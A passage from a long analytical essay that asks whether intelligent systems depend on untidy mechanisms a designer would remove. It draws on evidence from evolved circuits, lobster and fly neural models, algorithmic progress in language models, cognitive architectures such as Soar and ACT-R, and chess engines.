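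They then added a stronger hypothesis, "tricky cognitive synergy", which holds that for any task, some simple program built only for that task will do better than a partial mind with six of its ten components. They thought this plausible because a component that has to cooperate with many others must be more flexible than one that works alone, and so takes longer to build. They had found this in their own work on the OpenCog system. A half-built mind would therefore be worse at making coffee than a coffee-making program, and worse at answering questions about stories than a program built for that, even if its design was sound.

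Goertzel and Wigmore concluded that builders shouldn't worry much about producing impressive intermediate results. A team with a hopeless design would find this just as comforting. They knew how it might look, said they would celebrate a good way to measure partial progress, and admitted that they had proved nothing. But if they are right, promising and doomed projects will look alike for most of their duration, and the people who fund or join them can't do much about it.

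### Problems without a short theory

In the essay *Artificial Intelligence*, the vision researcher David Marr (1977) asked whether every problem a mind solves has a solution that people can state briefly, and he separated two cases. A problem has a Type 1 theory if people can say what is being computed, and why, without saying how. For example, the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into frequencies, has one theory and many algorithms. A problem has only a Type 2 theory if many processes solve it by acting at once and their interaction "is its own simplest description".

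Marr's best candidate for Type 2 was predicting how a protein folds, a problem on which learned systems later did very well. Many forces act on the protein's chain as it folds. Only a few of the possible interactions matter at any moment, but those few are decisive, and they change from stage to stage. A simplified theory has to ignore some interactions, so it will fail if most interactions are crucial at some stage. This resembles Loosemore's picture, in which leaving out a small remainder ruins the result.

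Marr's other examples give less reason to doubt that performance splits into parts. He suspected that separating an object from its background in an image has no single theory, because it draws on many unrelated facts about the physical world. Researchers would have to work out the techniques one by one, but he expected each to improve performance. Marr also thought the visual system as a whole had to be roughly modular, since otherwise evolution could hardly have kept adding new abilities to it. So a Type 2 solution, like a scruffy design, can consist entirely of parts with stated jobs.

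The study of texture gave Marr a small example of a clean theory that fell slightly short. The vision scientist Béla Julesz had proposed that people can tell two textures apart only if the textures differ in simple statistics of brightness, taken at single points or pairs of points. The theory fitted much of the data, but Julesz himself found textures that differ in their pair statistics and still look the same. Marr's own account used several processes that group marks in the image, with seemingly arbitrary preferences, such as one for vertical and horizontal arrangements. He thought this uglier account was probably closer to the truth.

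Marr was just as worried about researchers giving up too early. Someone with a large, clumsy program that works can't rule out a clean Type 1 theory hidden beneath its many small programming decisions. Failing to find such a theory doesn't show that none exists. Marr also noted that the two types are ends of a spectrum, and he advised working first on problems that probably have Type 1 solutions.

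### What a search finds

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram (2024) argued that machine learning mostly doesn't build mechanisms that people could explain. His argument rests on what he calls computational irreducibility, which means that the only way to learn a process's outcome is to run every step. Loosemore's global-local disconnect is a closely related idea. Wolfram thinks training picks out irreducible computations that happen to give the right answers.

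Wolfram tried this on systems much simpler than neural networks. In one experiment, a row of cells changes step by step, and each cell follows one of two fixed rules at each step. The program is the choice of rule for each cell at each step. Wolfram wanted a pattern that starts from one black cell and survives for exactly 50 steps. His computer switched the rule at one random place, kept the change unless it made the result worse, and repeated the process. This worked, and different runs found different solutions, most of which had no mechanism anyone could identify. With 50,000 such changes, the same method found a program that computes a simple numerical function. Wolfram compares the results to a wall built from whatever stones were lying around, where the only explanation for the pattern is that those stones fitted.

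He concluded that people have to choose between power and understanding. He thought that machine learning forced to produce understandable solutions would lose access to irreducible computations, and would then be unlikely to achieve its present successes. In effect, he predicted a performance gap for cleaned-up designs in general.

Wolfram's experiments only weakly support that. In the 50-step task, a person can reach the goal by placing a single copy of the second rule in the right spot. This solution scores exactly as well as the tangled ones that the random search normally finds instead. So a search may return a tangled solution even when a clean one exists, probably because there are so many more tangled ones. Harder tasks may have no clean solution, but he doesn't give an example of such a task. He also accepts that irreducible systems contain "pockets" of reducibility in which people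 can find usable laws, though he isn't sure that these laws would explain how a network processes information.

Wolfram's search rewarded results and nothing else. Two well-known experiments show that searches can find modular solutions when the conditions are different.

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous Evolution of Modularity and Network Motifs*, evolved small simulated logic circuits with four inputs, W, X, Y and Z. One goal was to switch on when exactly one of X and Y was on *and* exactly one of Z and W was on. The other goal replaced this *and* with *or*. When the goal stayed fixed, tangled circuits evolved. When Kashtan and Alon alternated the goals every 20 generations, the circuits developed separate modules for the two "exactly one" tests and a third module that combined the results. A few changes to the third module were then enough to meet the new goal after each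 switch. The modularity faded once the goal stopped changing. Their explanation was that a modular circuit usually has many possible extra connections that would improve its score on a fixed goal but break up its modules.

Changing goals play the same role as the phone calls that interrupt work in Simon's story. Without interruptions, modules bring little benefit, and a tangled design can be as good or slightly better. How the goals change also matters. Kashtan and Alon's goals shared the same subgoals, and goals that varied at random didn't lead to modular designs.

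In *The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity* (2013), Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson kept the goal fixed and penalized connections instead. They evolved networks to detect whether the left four and the right four of eight pixels both contained a certain kind of pattern. They selected some populations for performance alone, and others for both performance and fewer, shorter connections. More than half of the runs with the connection penalty ended with separate modules for the left and right sides, compared with none of the runs without it. The networks evolved with the penalty also performed slightly better, and adapted faster when the researchers changed the goal.

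In this experiment, the tidier structure came with no performance gap. But both groups chose tasks they knew would split neatly, so their results show when evolution will find a division that already exists in the task. Most of what a mind does may not divide that way. A module can also be messy inside. Separating the left half of a network from the right makes each half easier to study, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand either half.

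### What ablation can show

Ablation works well if the parts' contributions simply add up. The table gives made-up scores for two systems in which they don't.

| | Both parts | Without A | Without B | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B back each other up | 90 | 90 | 90 | 40 |
| A and B only work together | 90 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

In the system with a backup, removing either part does no harm, so someone testing one part at a time would call both useless. Together they are worth 50 points. In the other system, each part seems to be worth 30 points, which suggests 60 for the pair, but removing both costs only 30. The standard measure of interaction is

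*S*(both) − *S*(without A) − *S*(without B) + *S*(without either)

where *S* is the score. It is zero when contributions add up, −50 for the backups and +30 for the partners.

Researchers can calculate this only if they test the combinations. Ten parts have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which may be feasible to test, but fifty parts have more than 10¹⁵. Even if researchers test every combination, there may be no single correct way to divide the credit. If they remove the two backups one after the other, the one removed last appears to be worth all 50 points.

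A commenter on Goertzel and Wigmore's post, who worked in neuropsychological assessment, described a similar problem with patients. Tests can reliably show that someone with a brain injury has trouble planning. But planning depends on many processes working together, and it is very hard to tell which of them a particular patient's injury has damaged.

Joint ablations can show whether two parts overlap or need each other, but not what either part does. If removing one part alone makes no difference, that part may be safe to leave out only while its backup remains. Removing many odd-looking parts at once could therefore hurt performance even if removing any one of them would not.

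### How separate are improvements to language models?

Language-model developers have spent years adding parts for stated reasons, so researchers can check how well the separate improvements account for the total. The usual measure of an improvement is its compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 5 means the new method reaches the same loss as the old one with a fifth of the computation. In an earlier estimate, Ho and colleagues put the total gain from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000.

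In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without various well-known changes. Some changed the network, such as how it keeps track of word order or rescales its signals, and others changed the training procedure. Most gave less than a twofold gain. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing an older kind of network called an LSTM with the transformer, gave a predicted total of 21.7, but the measured gain from combining the changes was 7.9.

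The improvements evidently overlap, as backups do. If they had depended on each other as cognitive synergy suggests, their combined gain should have been larger than the product of their separate gains. This is only modest evidence against synergy, because a change usually becomes well known by helping on its own, so a list of famous improvements will tend to leave out changes that help only in combination with others.

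All these gains are far below 22,000, and Gundlach and colleagues think the main reason is scale. They fitted a curve to each type of network,

*L* − 1.9 = *A* · *C*⁻ᵅ

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the amount of computation and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model could avoid. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. With ten times the computation, the avoidable part of the loss falls by about 19% for the transformer and 14% for the LSTM, so the transformer's lead keeps growing. Its gain over the LSTM was 7.9 at one level of loss and 29 at a lower one. The other architectural changes that developers had made since 2017 hardly affected the exponent.

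Gundlach and colleagues then extended these curves to the amount of computation that large models used in 2023, and could account for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. That leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Because the gains multiply, they compared contributions on a logarithmic scale, where 88% of the total came from the switch to transformers and better advice about how to divide a computing budget between a larger network and more training data.

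The exact total is not very reliable. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers roughly a hundred-thousandfold increase in computation. Changing the gap between the exponents by up to 25% in either direction would put the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curve fixed to a measured point. The researchers also warn that hardly anyone has studied how best to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Something similar happened with a simple optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes). The researchers found it almost impossible to use on transformers above a certain batch size, but others have shown that it does nearly as well as the usual optimizer with the right settings. Much of its poor performance, which had long seemed inherent, came from how people were running it.

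How much a part appears to contribute also depends on what you compare it with and at what size, so you have to state both. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger transformers with a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of the network for each word. The efficiency of this series appears to grow by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at about twice that of ordinary transformers.

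People designed every one of these changes and could state its purpose, so none of this required messy mechanisms. Parts can have clear purposes and still make contributions that nobody can separate. But scale still causes a practical problem for anyone cleaning up a system. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might make small models worse and large models better. A team that tested such a method on a small prototype would measure worse results and throw the method out.

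## Do evolved circuits and brains depend on details a designer would remove?

Loosemore's concept-builders were imaginary, but a real circuit has some of the same properties. Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, produced it in the mid-1990s by having a program evolve settings for a chip. The circuit does its one task almost perfectly, but it relies on some components that have no visible connection to its output, and careful copies of it don't work.

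### Thompson's tone detector

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip that software can rewire. His chip had a grid of 4,096 cells, each able to perform a simple logical operation on signals from its neighbours. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used only a 10 × 10 corner of the grid, and 1,800 bits specified what those 100 cells did and how they connected. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

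This would be easy for a circuit with a clock or with components that charge at a known rate, because it could time the tone, but Thompson supplied neither. A cell passes on a signal within a few billionths of a second, while the two tones repeat every thousandth and every ten-thousandth of a second. The cells therefore had to measure intervals far longer than their own delays, and many people told Thompson it couldn't be done.

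The program started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the output. It then kept the best string and bred 49 new ones, mostly from the better performers, by splicing pairs together and flipping a few bits at random. Leaving out a constant factor, the score was

*F* = | *k*₁*V*₁ − *k*₂*V*₁₀ |

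where *V*₁ and *V*₁₀ are the total output recorded during the 1 kHz and 10 kHz bursts. The constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ are almost equal, and Thompson chose them so that a circuit that merely copied its input would score zero.

None of the first 50 strings could do the task at all. After about 4,100 generations, Thompson could see no errors on an oscilloscope, and he took the best string of generation 5,000 as the final circuit. The run took two to three weeks and about 250,000 tests. There were 2¹⁸⁰⁰ (roughly 10⁵⁴²) possible settings.

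Thompson ran his search on an ordinary desktop PC, though Loosemore thought that searching for messy mechanisms might take a computer the size of a planet. The search worked because Thompson's scoring rule rewarded very slight improvements, much as the clicking dials helped Simon's burglar. His earlier experiments, in which he checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1, had failed. So a search can find a messy mechanism with little computing power if the score rises a little at each step, at least on a task this small.

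### The cells that went nowhere

To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson first traced every path that could lead to the output, which left about half of the cells and wires. He then held cells at a constant value one by one, releasing any that lowered the score. In the end, he could hold all but 32 cells constant at once without lowering the score, although some of the held cells still carried signals between their neighbours.

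He nearly missed the effect of certain cells in one corner. Holding any one of them constant lowered the score too little to detect, but holding them all constant did obvious damage. To check those cells, he had to watch the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time, looking for rare spikes.

Some of the 32 cells were not on any path to the output. Holding most of these constant caused only small faults, such as an occasional stray pulse or a short delay. But holding one of them constant made the circuit fail badly, even though no other cell received the result it computed (two other signals did pass through it). Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

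An engineer tidying up the circuit diagram would have deleted the stray cells. Each cell on the chip is a small group of transistors that amplifies its input very strongly. Engineers follow design rules that make the cells behave like logic gates, which deal in zeros and ones, but Thompson's program had no such rules. The stray cells are a messy mechanism at the level of logic, because the circuit needs them even though they have no meaning in a description of its logic.

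The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked perfectly within the 10 °C temperature range it was exposed to during the run. When Thompson put a 60-watt bulb next to the chip, or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening, the output began to flicker on one of the tones. The same settings did worse on another chip of the same model, and scored about 7% lower in a different part of the original chip. But a different string from the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in that part, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance there.

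Other groups found the same sensitivity. In *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), researchers evolved circuits to switch on and off at a chosen rate, but the rate changed with the temperature and from one piece of silicon to another. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) describes a circuit evolved by Paul Layzell, who worked with Thompson. It was supposed to generate its own signal, but it acted as a radio and passed on the hum of a nearby computer. Part of the mechanism was outside the circuit, so pruning the circuit would not have revealed that part.

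### How far analysis got

Thompson and Layzell later tried to work out how the tone detector functioned. They drew it as an ordinary logic diagram with three regions. The diagram contains several loops, and a signal circulating in them would be a natural way to keep time. But whenever the input goes high, all the loops in two of the regions break within 20 billionths of a second, and those regions freeze until the input goes low again. The third region, which holds the output, was also still.

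Yet within 200 billionths of a second after a pulse ended, the output was correct for its length. The circuit had apparently measured an interval during which it was inactive. Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe, so they monitored the chip's power consumption, routed internal signals to the outside one at a time, and built a detector for pulses too brief to see, but they found no activity.

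They had more success explaining what happens after the pulse. The first region starts to oscillate in one of two ways, depending on the pulse's length, and the other two regions turn that difference into a steady output. This works only if the signals between the regions arrive with the right delays. The stray cells all lie on or beside the paths of those signals, and changing the delays in a simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells. So the stray cells adjust the timing, a function that people can state.

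They never identified the timer. Their best guess was that some unintended capacitance in the chip slowly charges or discharges during the pulse. They ruled out most other explanations, including heating. Their digital simulation never worked, even when they varied the delays and capacitances, and neither did a version they built from separate small chips. Both copies preserved the logic but left out some physical property of the original chip.

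This is good evidence for part of Loosemore's argument. People who copied the circuit at the level of description they found natural lost the behaviour completely, and they learned little from the failed copies about what was missing. It is weaker evidence for his claim that nobody could ever explain the odd mechanisms. Two researchers with modest equipment explained most of this circuit, including the parts that had looked most senseless. They also showed that long-term malfunctions were very unlikely, because each high input resets the whole circuit to a fixed state.

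A conventional circuit with a clock could do the same task, though, so the evolved circuit isn't evidence that a cleaned-up design must score lower. Thompson thought the evolved circuit used much less silicon than a human designer would need without outside components, but he admitted that a genius might prove him wrong. If he was right, messy mechanisms let a very small circuit do a task that a clean one would need more parts for, and designers who have room for those parts can use the clean one.

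### Breeding for more than one chip

Thompson expected a circuit that had only run on one chip to rely on that chip's peculiarities. In the experiment behind *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998), he therefore evolved the final population further on five chips at once, at different extremes of the conditions he wanted the circuit to tolerate, including temperature, supply voltage and differences in manufacture. Circuits weren't guaranteed to cope with conditions they hadn't met, but a degree of robustness evolved in four out of five cases.

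In a further experiment, Thompson and Layzell (2000), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, tested circuits under a range of conditions and gave them an optional 6 MHz clock signal, which the resulting circuit used. This time a purely digital simulation behaved exactly like the physical circuit, although no rule required the circuit to follow digital logic. The circuit still produced many brief, untidy signals that a human designer would probably have avoided.

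The experiment added a clock and varied the conditions at the same time, so we can't tell which change removed the dependence on physical quirks. Either explanation counts against the idea that evolved systems need such quirks. A circuit that has to work on several chips can't rely on a mechanism that exists on only one of them, and a circuit with a clock has less need to get its timing from stray capacitance. Kashtan and Alon saw a similar effect on the layout of simulated circuits when they evolved them under alternating goals.

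The freedom to break design rules did have benefits. Thompson and colleagues (1999), in *Explorations in design space*, evolved a robot controller with and without the usual constraints, and the unconstrained version used hardware capabilities that the constraints ruled out. They were more cautious about whether evolution could produce unconventional circuits that were better in practice, calling this a good working hypothesis and saying that useful examples were "in sight".

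Animal nervous systems are more like the circuits evolved on several chips than the original tone detector, because they have to keep working as the animal grows, changes temperature and loses cells. A brain that depended on a precise balance among all its components would be unlikely to last. The best test of this is a nervous system small enough that people can simulate millions of versions of it.

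### Twenty million versions of a lobster circuit

Lobsters and crabs have a cluster of neurons, the stomatogastric ganglion, that controls muscles in the stomach. One of its circuits produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts in a repeating sequence. Biologists know the wiring of this circuit, so they can ask how precise its connection strengths have to be.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) built a simplified model with three neurons and seven connections. They prepared five versions of the first neuron, five of the second and six of the third. Four of the connections could have five strengths and the other three could have six, always including zero. That gives

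5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000

circuits, and they simulated all of them.

About 4 million of the circuits, or 20%, produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter test, based on 15 features of the rhythm they had recorded in 99 lobsters, such as burst length and the gaps between bursts. A circuit passed if every feature was within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total.

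These circuits varied widely. They included all 150 combinations of the three neurons. Six of the seven connections took every strength the researchers had tested, from zero to strong enough to control the receiving neuron almost completely. The seventh, from the second neuron to the third, exceeded a low value in only 0.1% of the successful circuits. Biologists had already found that this connection is weak in real animals. Even circuits that matched one another to within 10% on all 15 features could have very different settings.

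So the rhythm doesn't depend on a single delicate balance. The possible strengths included zero, and for each of the seven connections, some circuit worked without it when the other settings suited its absence. Cutting a connection might stop the rhythm in one circuit even though a designer who could choose the other settings wouldn't need that connection.

The 2.2% figure depends on which strengths were tested. Prinz and colleagues also picked their model neurons from an earlier collection of almost 1.7 million because they behaved like real ones in isolation. The share would probably have been much smaller if they had picked neurons at random. Many different settings work, but even with these neurons, nearly 98% of the circuits failed.

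A later study, *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, used a model of the same circuit with 31 adjustable settings to test whether the working versions are connected. It found that someone could move gradually between two very different versions without losing the rhythm, while small steps in certain other directions destroyed it. This is close to the smooth region in which Loosemore placed the human brain, except that it is smooth only in some directions, so a builder would need to be careful about which settings to change together.

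*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* tested 100 model circuits that had different settings but similar rhythms. The circuits tolerated changes to the connections between neurons better than changes to the neurons' own electrical properties. Someone copying this circuit should therefore focus more on getting the neurons right.

Copying an average animal could also go wrong. Suppose, to simplify, that a circuit works whenever the strengths of two connections multiply to 1. One animal has strengths of 0.1 and 10, and another has 10 and 0.1. Both are healthy, but averaging them gives 5.05 for each connection, and a product of about 25 instead of 1. Goaillard and colleagues (2009), who measured a real circuit in crabs, stressed the need to take many measurements from the same animal for this sort of reason. Loosemore wanted to copy the mind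 from the findings of cognitive psychology, most of which are averages over many people.

All this concerns one undisturbed rhythm. Real pyloric circuits also change their rhythm in response to various chemicals, and Prinz and colleagues acknowledged that fewer of their models might pass if they had to do that too. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* similarly notes that circuits with apparently identical output can turn out to differ once someone disturbs them. A simplified copy might therefore match an animal on 15 features and still fail on an untested one.

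### How complicated is one neuron?

The units in an artificial network are loosely based on neurons, but they do little more than add up their weighted inputs. A neuron in the cortex has thousands of inputs spread along branching fibres called dendrites. Inputs that arrive close together on one branch can have a much larger effect than the same inputs spread out. If this effect matters, building a brain-like system from simple units removes something important.

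In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of a large neuron from rat cortex. The networks had to predict the neuron's voltage and the timing of its output pulses to the millisecond. A good match required five to eight layers. After the researchers removed the simulated neuron's NMDA receptors, which respond more strongly when their part of the dendrite is already active, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

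Most of the extra complexity evidently came from one identifiable mechanism. A designer could easily leave it out of a tidy model, but biologists know what it does, so it isn't messy in Loosemore's sense.

The result also shows that an artificial network can reproduce the neuron's behaviour well without dendrites, ion channels or receptors. A copy can use any mechanism that preserves the relation between input and output. However, the artificial network is no easier to understand than the neuron, so it doesn't count as a cleaned-up version.

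Beniaguev and colleagues compared their networks with a simulated neuron, not living tissue, and removed the receptor to see whether the neuron became easier to imitate. They didn't test whether an animal with simpler neurons would think less well, so their results don't show that a brain needs neurons this complicated. A brain might use the full abilities of each neuron, or it might need only a rough version of them.

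### Flies with simplified neurons

Researchers can test the rough version in the fruit fly because they have a connectome, a map of its brain's wiring down to individual connections. Two groups kept the fly's wiring but replaced its neurons with very simple ones, because a connectome doesn't record each neuron's electrical properties. This is roughly the opposite of the approach one would take based on the crustacean results.

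Philip Shiu and colleagues modelled the whole brain in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), with more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million connections. Every neuron followed the same rule. Its voltage *v* drifts back to a resting level *v*₀ unless inputs push it up or down,

τ · d*v*/d*t* = −(*v* − *v*₀) + input

and it fires and resets when *v* reaches a threshold. The strength of each input depended on the number of connections between the two neurons, and its sign on the chemical that the sending neuron was predicted to release. Shape, most chemical signalling and all differences between types of neuron were gone.

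When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to neurons that respond to sugar in real flies and that flies need to start feeding. The model also predicted which neurons in the feeding region would trigger the motor neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. The researchers tested this by switching on such neurons with light in living flies, and the predictions were largely correct. The model also did well on a grooming circuit.

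In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network of simplified neurons using the wiring among 64 types of neuron in the fly's motion-detecting pathways. They trained it to detect motion in videos by adjusting the unknown properties of the neurons and connections. Its predictions of what individual types respond to agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, even though it wasn't trained to match recordings of neurons. The method should work best where each neuron connects to relatively few others, as is usual in brains.

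In both models, the researchers could leave out nearly everything about the individual neuron and still predict which neurons respond to what, but they needed the wiring. Lappalainen and colleagues also needed a task to fill in the missing settings. These are demanding tests for models this simple, but much easier than reproducing a fly. Neither model learns from experience, gets hungry or chooses between feeding and escaping. The failures Loosemore predicted would show up in abilities like these, which need many parts of the brain to work together over a long time.

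### The state of brain emulation

Brain emulation means simulating a particular brain closely enough that the simulation does what the brain would do. It is the most literal way to follow Loosemore's advice to stay close to a design that works. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Niccolò Zanichelli and colleagues, divides the work into recording what brains do, mapping their structure, and building models from the results. These three areas have progressed unevenly.

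Brain mapping has advanced quickly. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with around half a billion connections, and recordings of some 75,000 neurons from the same animal. Computing power is also less of an obstacle than it was. Later that year, a team used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse cortex with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion connections. The simulation demonstrated scale more than accuracy, since it drew on general data about mice and didn't reproduce any one mouse's wiring or behaviour.

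Reproducing behaviour is the hard part, even for a very small animal. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. No simulation of its nervous system yet reproduces the worm's full range of behaviour.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Francesco Randi and colleagues activated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The signals didn't spread the way models based on the wiring map predicted. The researchers repeated some of the measurements in mutant worms that lacked one kind of chemical signalling, and traced part of the discrepancy to molecules that travel between neurons outside the mapped connections. A builder who copied every mapped connection would have left these signals out. Comparing the model with the worm one neuron at a time, instead of relying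 on a single overall score, gave the researchers a clue about what was missing.

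## Can training find what designers could not?

Loosemore thought that building a tidy mind and then searching for its missing mechanisms might take a computer the size of a planet. Training a network is also a search for mechanisms, and companies do it in months with computers that fit in a few buildings. As with Simon's safe, whether such a search is feasible depends mostly on how much credit a partly right answer gets.

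Suppose 200 yes-or-no choices specify the missing mechanism. There are then 2²⁰⁰ (about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰) candidates, far too many to try if only a completely correct answer earns any score. But if each choice affects the score separately, a search can try both settings of each choice and keep the better one, which takes 400 tests.

Real mechanisms probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose the choices come in groups of *k*, and a group raises the score only when everything in it is right. Trying every setting of one group at a time takes

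(200 / *k*) · 2ᵏ

tests.

| Choices that must be right together | Tests | Time at a million tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | less than a thousandth of a second |
| 10 | 20,480 | 0.02 seconds |
| 20 | 10.5 million | 10 seconds |
| 40 | 5.5 trillion | 64 days |
| 50 | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 143 years |
| 200 | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | 5 × 10⁴⁶ years |

These figures are optimistic, because they assume the searcher knows which choices belong together. But they show that for Loosemore's claim to hold, the mechanisms would have to come in large groups that do nothing until they are complete. He argued for a different property, that the mechanisms' form bears no relation to what they do. That stops people from reasoning their way to the answer, but a search only needs the score to change as it tries different designs. Thompson's program found the stray cells in his tone detector in about 250,000 tests, though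 nobody could have predicted them.

### How gradient descent uses partial credit

Training adjusts numbers instead of yes-or-no choices, so partial credit is easier to get. Suppose a small change to one weight raises the probability a language model gives the correct next word from 1.0% to 1.1%. The model's top guess is still wrong, so the number of correct answers doesn't change, but the loss falls from 4.61 to 4.51.

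Testing a billion weights one at a time would take a billion runs of the network. Backpropagation, the standard method of computing gradients, instead works backwards through the layers from the error. It finds the slope of the loss for every weight using roughly as much computation as two extra runs.

The slopes can still be useless if parts work only together. Take a mechanism with two weights, *a* and *b*, that works in proportion to their product, so that the loss is

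*L* = (1 − *ab*)²

If both weights are zero, changing either one alone does nothing, so both slopes are zero and gradient descent never starts. If both weights start at 0.1, each slope is small but not zero, and strengthening one weight makes the other more useful. With a step size of 0.1, training nearly completes the mechanism in about 20 steps.

If ten weights multiply together and all start at 0.1, each slope is about two billionths, and training takes about 60 million steps. If they all start at 0.5, training takes fewer than 200. So gradient descent can easily train a pair of parts that need each other, but it can get stuck on a large set, and whether it does may depend on the starting values people choose. Much of the craft of training networks consists of making such choices.

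Gradient descent also guarantees little. It can settle where no small change helps, even if a large one would. Low loss on the training examples doesn't ensure low loss on new ones, and low loss may not bring the ability people wanted, since predicting the next word is a stand-in for what they hope the model will learn. In practice, large networks train much more reliably than these problems would suggest, and theorists can't yet fully explain why.

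Training's success doesn't quite answer Loosemore's argument, though. He had in mind a builder who already has a tidy design and needs an addition that fits it. Training usually adjusts all the weights together, so they can adapt to one another, which may be a much easier problem. A closer test is to replace one part of a designed system with a trained part and see whether the system improves, as chess programmers have done.

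### Soar, ACT-R and OpenCog

Soar uses a single set of mechanisms for every task, starting with if-then rules. When the rules don't settle what to do, the program treats the difficulty as a problem to solve, and a mechanism called chunking stores the result as a new rule. Rosenbloom recalls (*In Search of Insight*, 2025) that chunking grew out of work on the power law of practice, the finding that people keep getting faster at a task they repeat, but by less and less. Soar's best-known achievement is probably TacAir-Soar, which flew simulated American military aircraft in large exercises in the late 1990s.

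Newell thought Soar was so promising that he told Laird and Rosenbloom it was in the national interest for them to stay in Pittsburgh. In his memoir, Rosenbloom is more modest about how well a designed architecture can guide its designers. Soar's designers found a way for it to learn facts through chunking, without adding any new mechanism, and were surprised that it worked. They later replaced this method with separate memories for facts. Rosenbloom has also struggled for years to work out how chunking should function in Sigma, an architecture he built after Soar. He hoped the rest of the design would show him how, but says the guidance "has never been quite sufficient".

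ACT-R, which John Anderson and his colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon, is meant to predict how people think, including how long they take and what they get wrong. Its parts have exact definitions. For example, the ease of recalling a memory depends on its activation,

*B* = ln(Σ *t*ⱼ⁻ᵈ)

where *t*ⱼ is the time since the *j*th use of the memory and *d* is usually 0.5. A memory used 4 and 100 seconds ago has an activation of ln(0.5 + 0.1), or about −0.51, and without another use it will fade. Psychologists have fitted ACT-R models to a great many experiments, and the theory shaped algebra-tutoring software used in American schools. Its creators count a model that forgets as people do as a success, though an ordinary database would remember more.

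OpenCog, the open-source successor to Novamente, was Goertzel's attempt to get general intelligence from several methods of learning and reasoning that share one store of knowledge. Developers have used parts of it to control characters in virtual worlds, analyse genetic data and help robots hold conversations, but it hasn't produced general intelligence. Goertzel and his colleagues have been rewriting the system under the name Hyperon, and now expect it to rely partly on neural networks.

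The builders of Soar and ACT-R have also come to agree more. In 2017, Laird and Rosenbloom joined Christian Lebiere, who helped develop ACT-R, in proposing a "Common Model of Cognition" meant to capture what researchers agree on about humanlike minds. This agreement is some evidence that the broad plan is right, but it doesn't show that a system built to the plan would be capable.

None of these hand-built systems can do nearly as wide a range of tasks as a current language model. That is a poor record for hand-building as a strategy, but it's weak evidence that the systems fell short because they lacked messy mechanisms. Nobody has spent as much on Soar as a company spends on one large training run, and ACT-R wasn't designed to win on benchmarks. Nobody can measure a performance gap either, because there is no working original to compare these designs with.

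### Chess

A chess engine has two main parts. The search explores possible moves, the replies to them, and so on, and the evaluation scores how good the resulting positions look. For decades people wrote both. In a hand-written evaluation, a queen might count as nine pawns, with adjustments for an exposed king or a badly placed knight. Most engines used alpha-beta search, which skips lines that can't affect the choice of move. Once the search finds that a move loses a rook, it doesn't need to check whether another reply would be even worse.

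IBM's Deep Blue, which used an evaluation written by people and special chips for its search, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Similar engines running on ordinary computers later became far stronger than human players. A cleaned-up design can therefore far exceed human performance at a task that people once considered a mark of intelligence.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with only the rules. It played millions of games against itself to train a network that evaluated positions and suggested promising moves, and a search algorithm designed by people explored those moves. In a match of 1,000 games against the conventional engine Stockfish, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, taking 57.5% of the points.

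Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player rated *d* points above the opponent should score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

of the available points. AlphaZero's result corresponds to a lead of about 52 Elo. Stockfish 11, released in 2020 with its evaluation still hand-written, was 150 Elo stronger than the version that had lost to AlphaZero. Ratings from different opponents and time limits don't combine reliably, but people had clearly not run out of ways to improve a hand-built engine.

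In 2020, Stockfish's developers replaced the chess engine's hand-written evaluation with a small neural network. *Introducing NNUE evaluation* explains that the network was trained on evaluations of millions of positions at moderate search depth. In effect, it learned to predict the result of such a search without running it. Both evaluations used the same alpha-beta search, so people could compare them directly.

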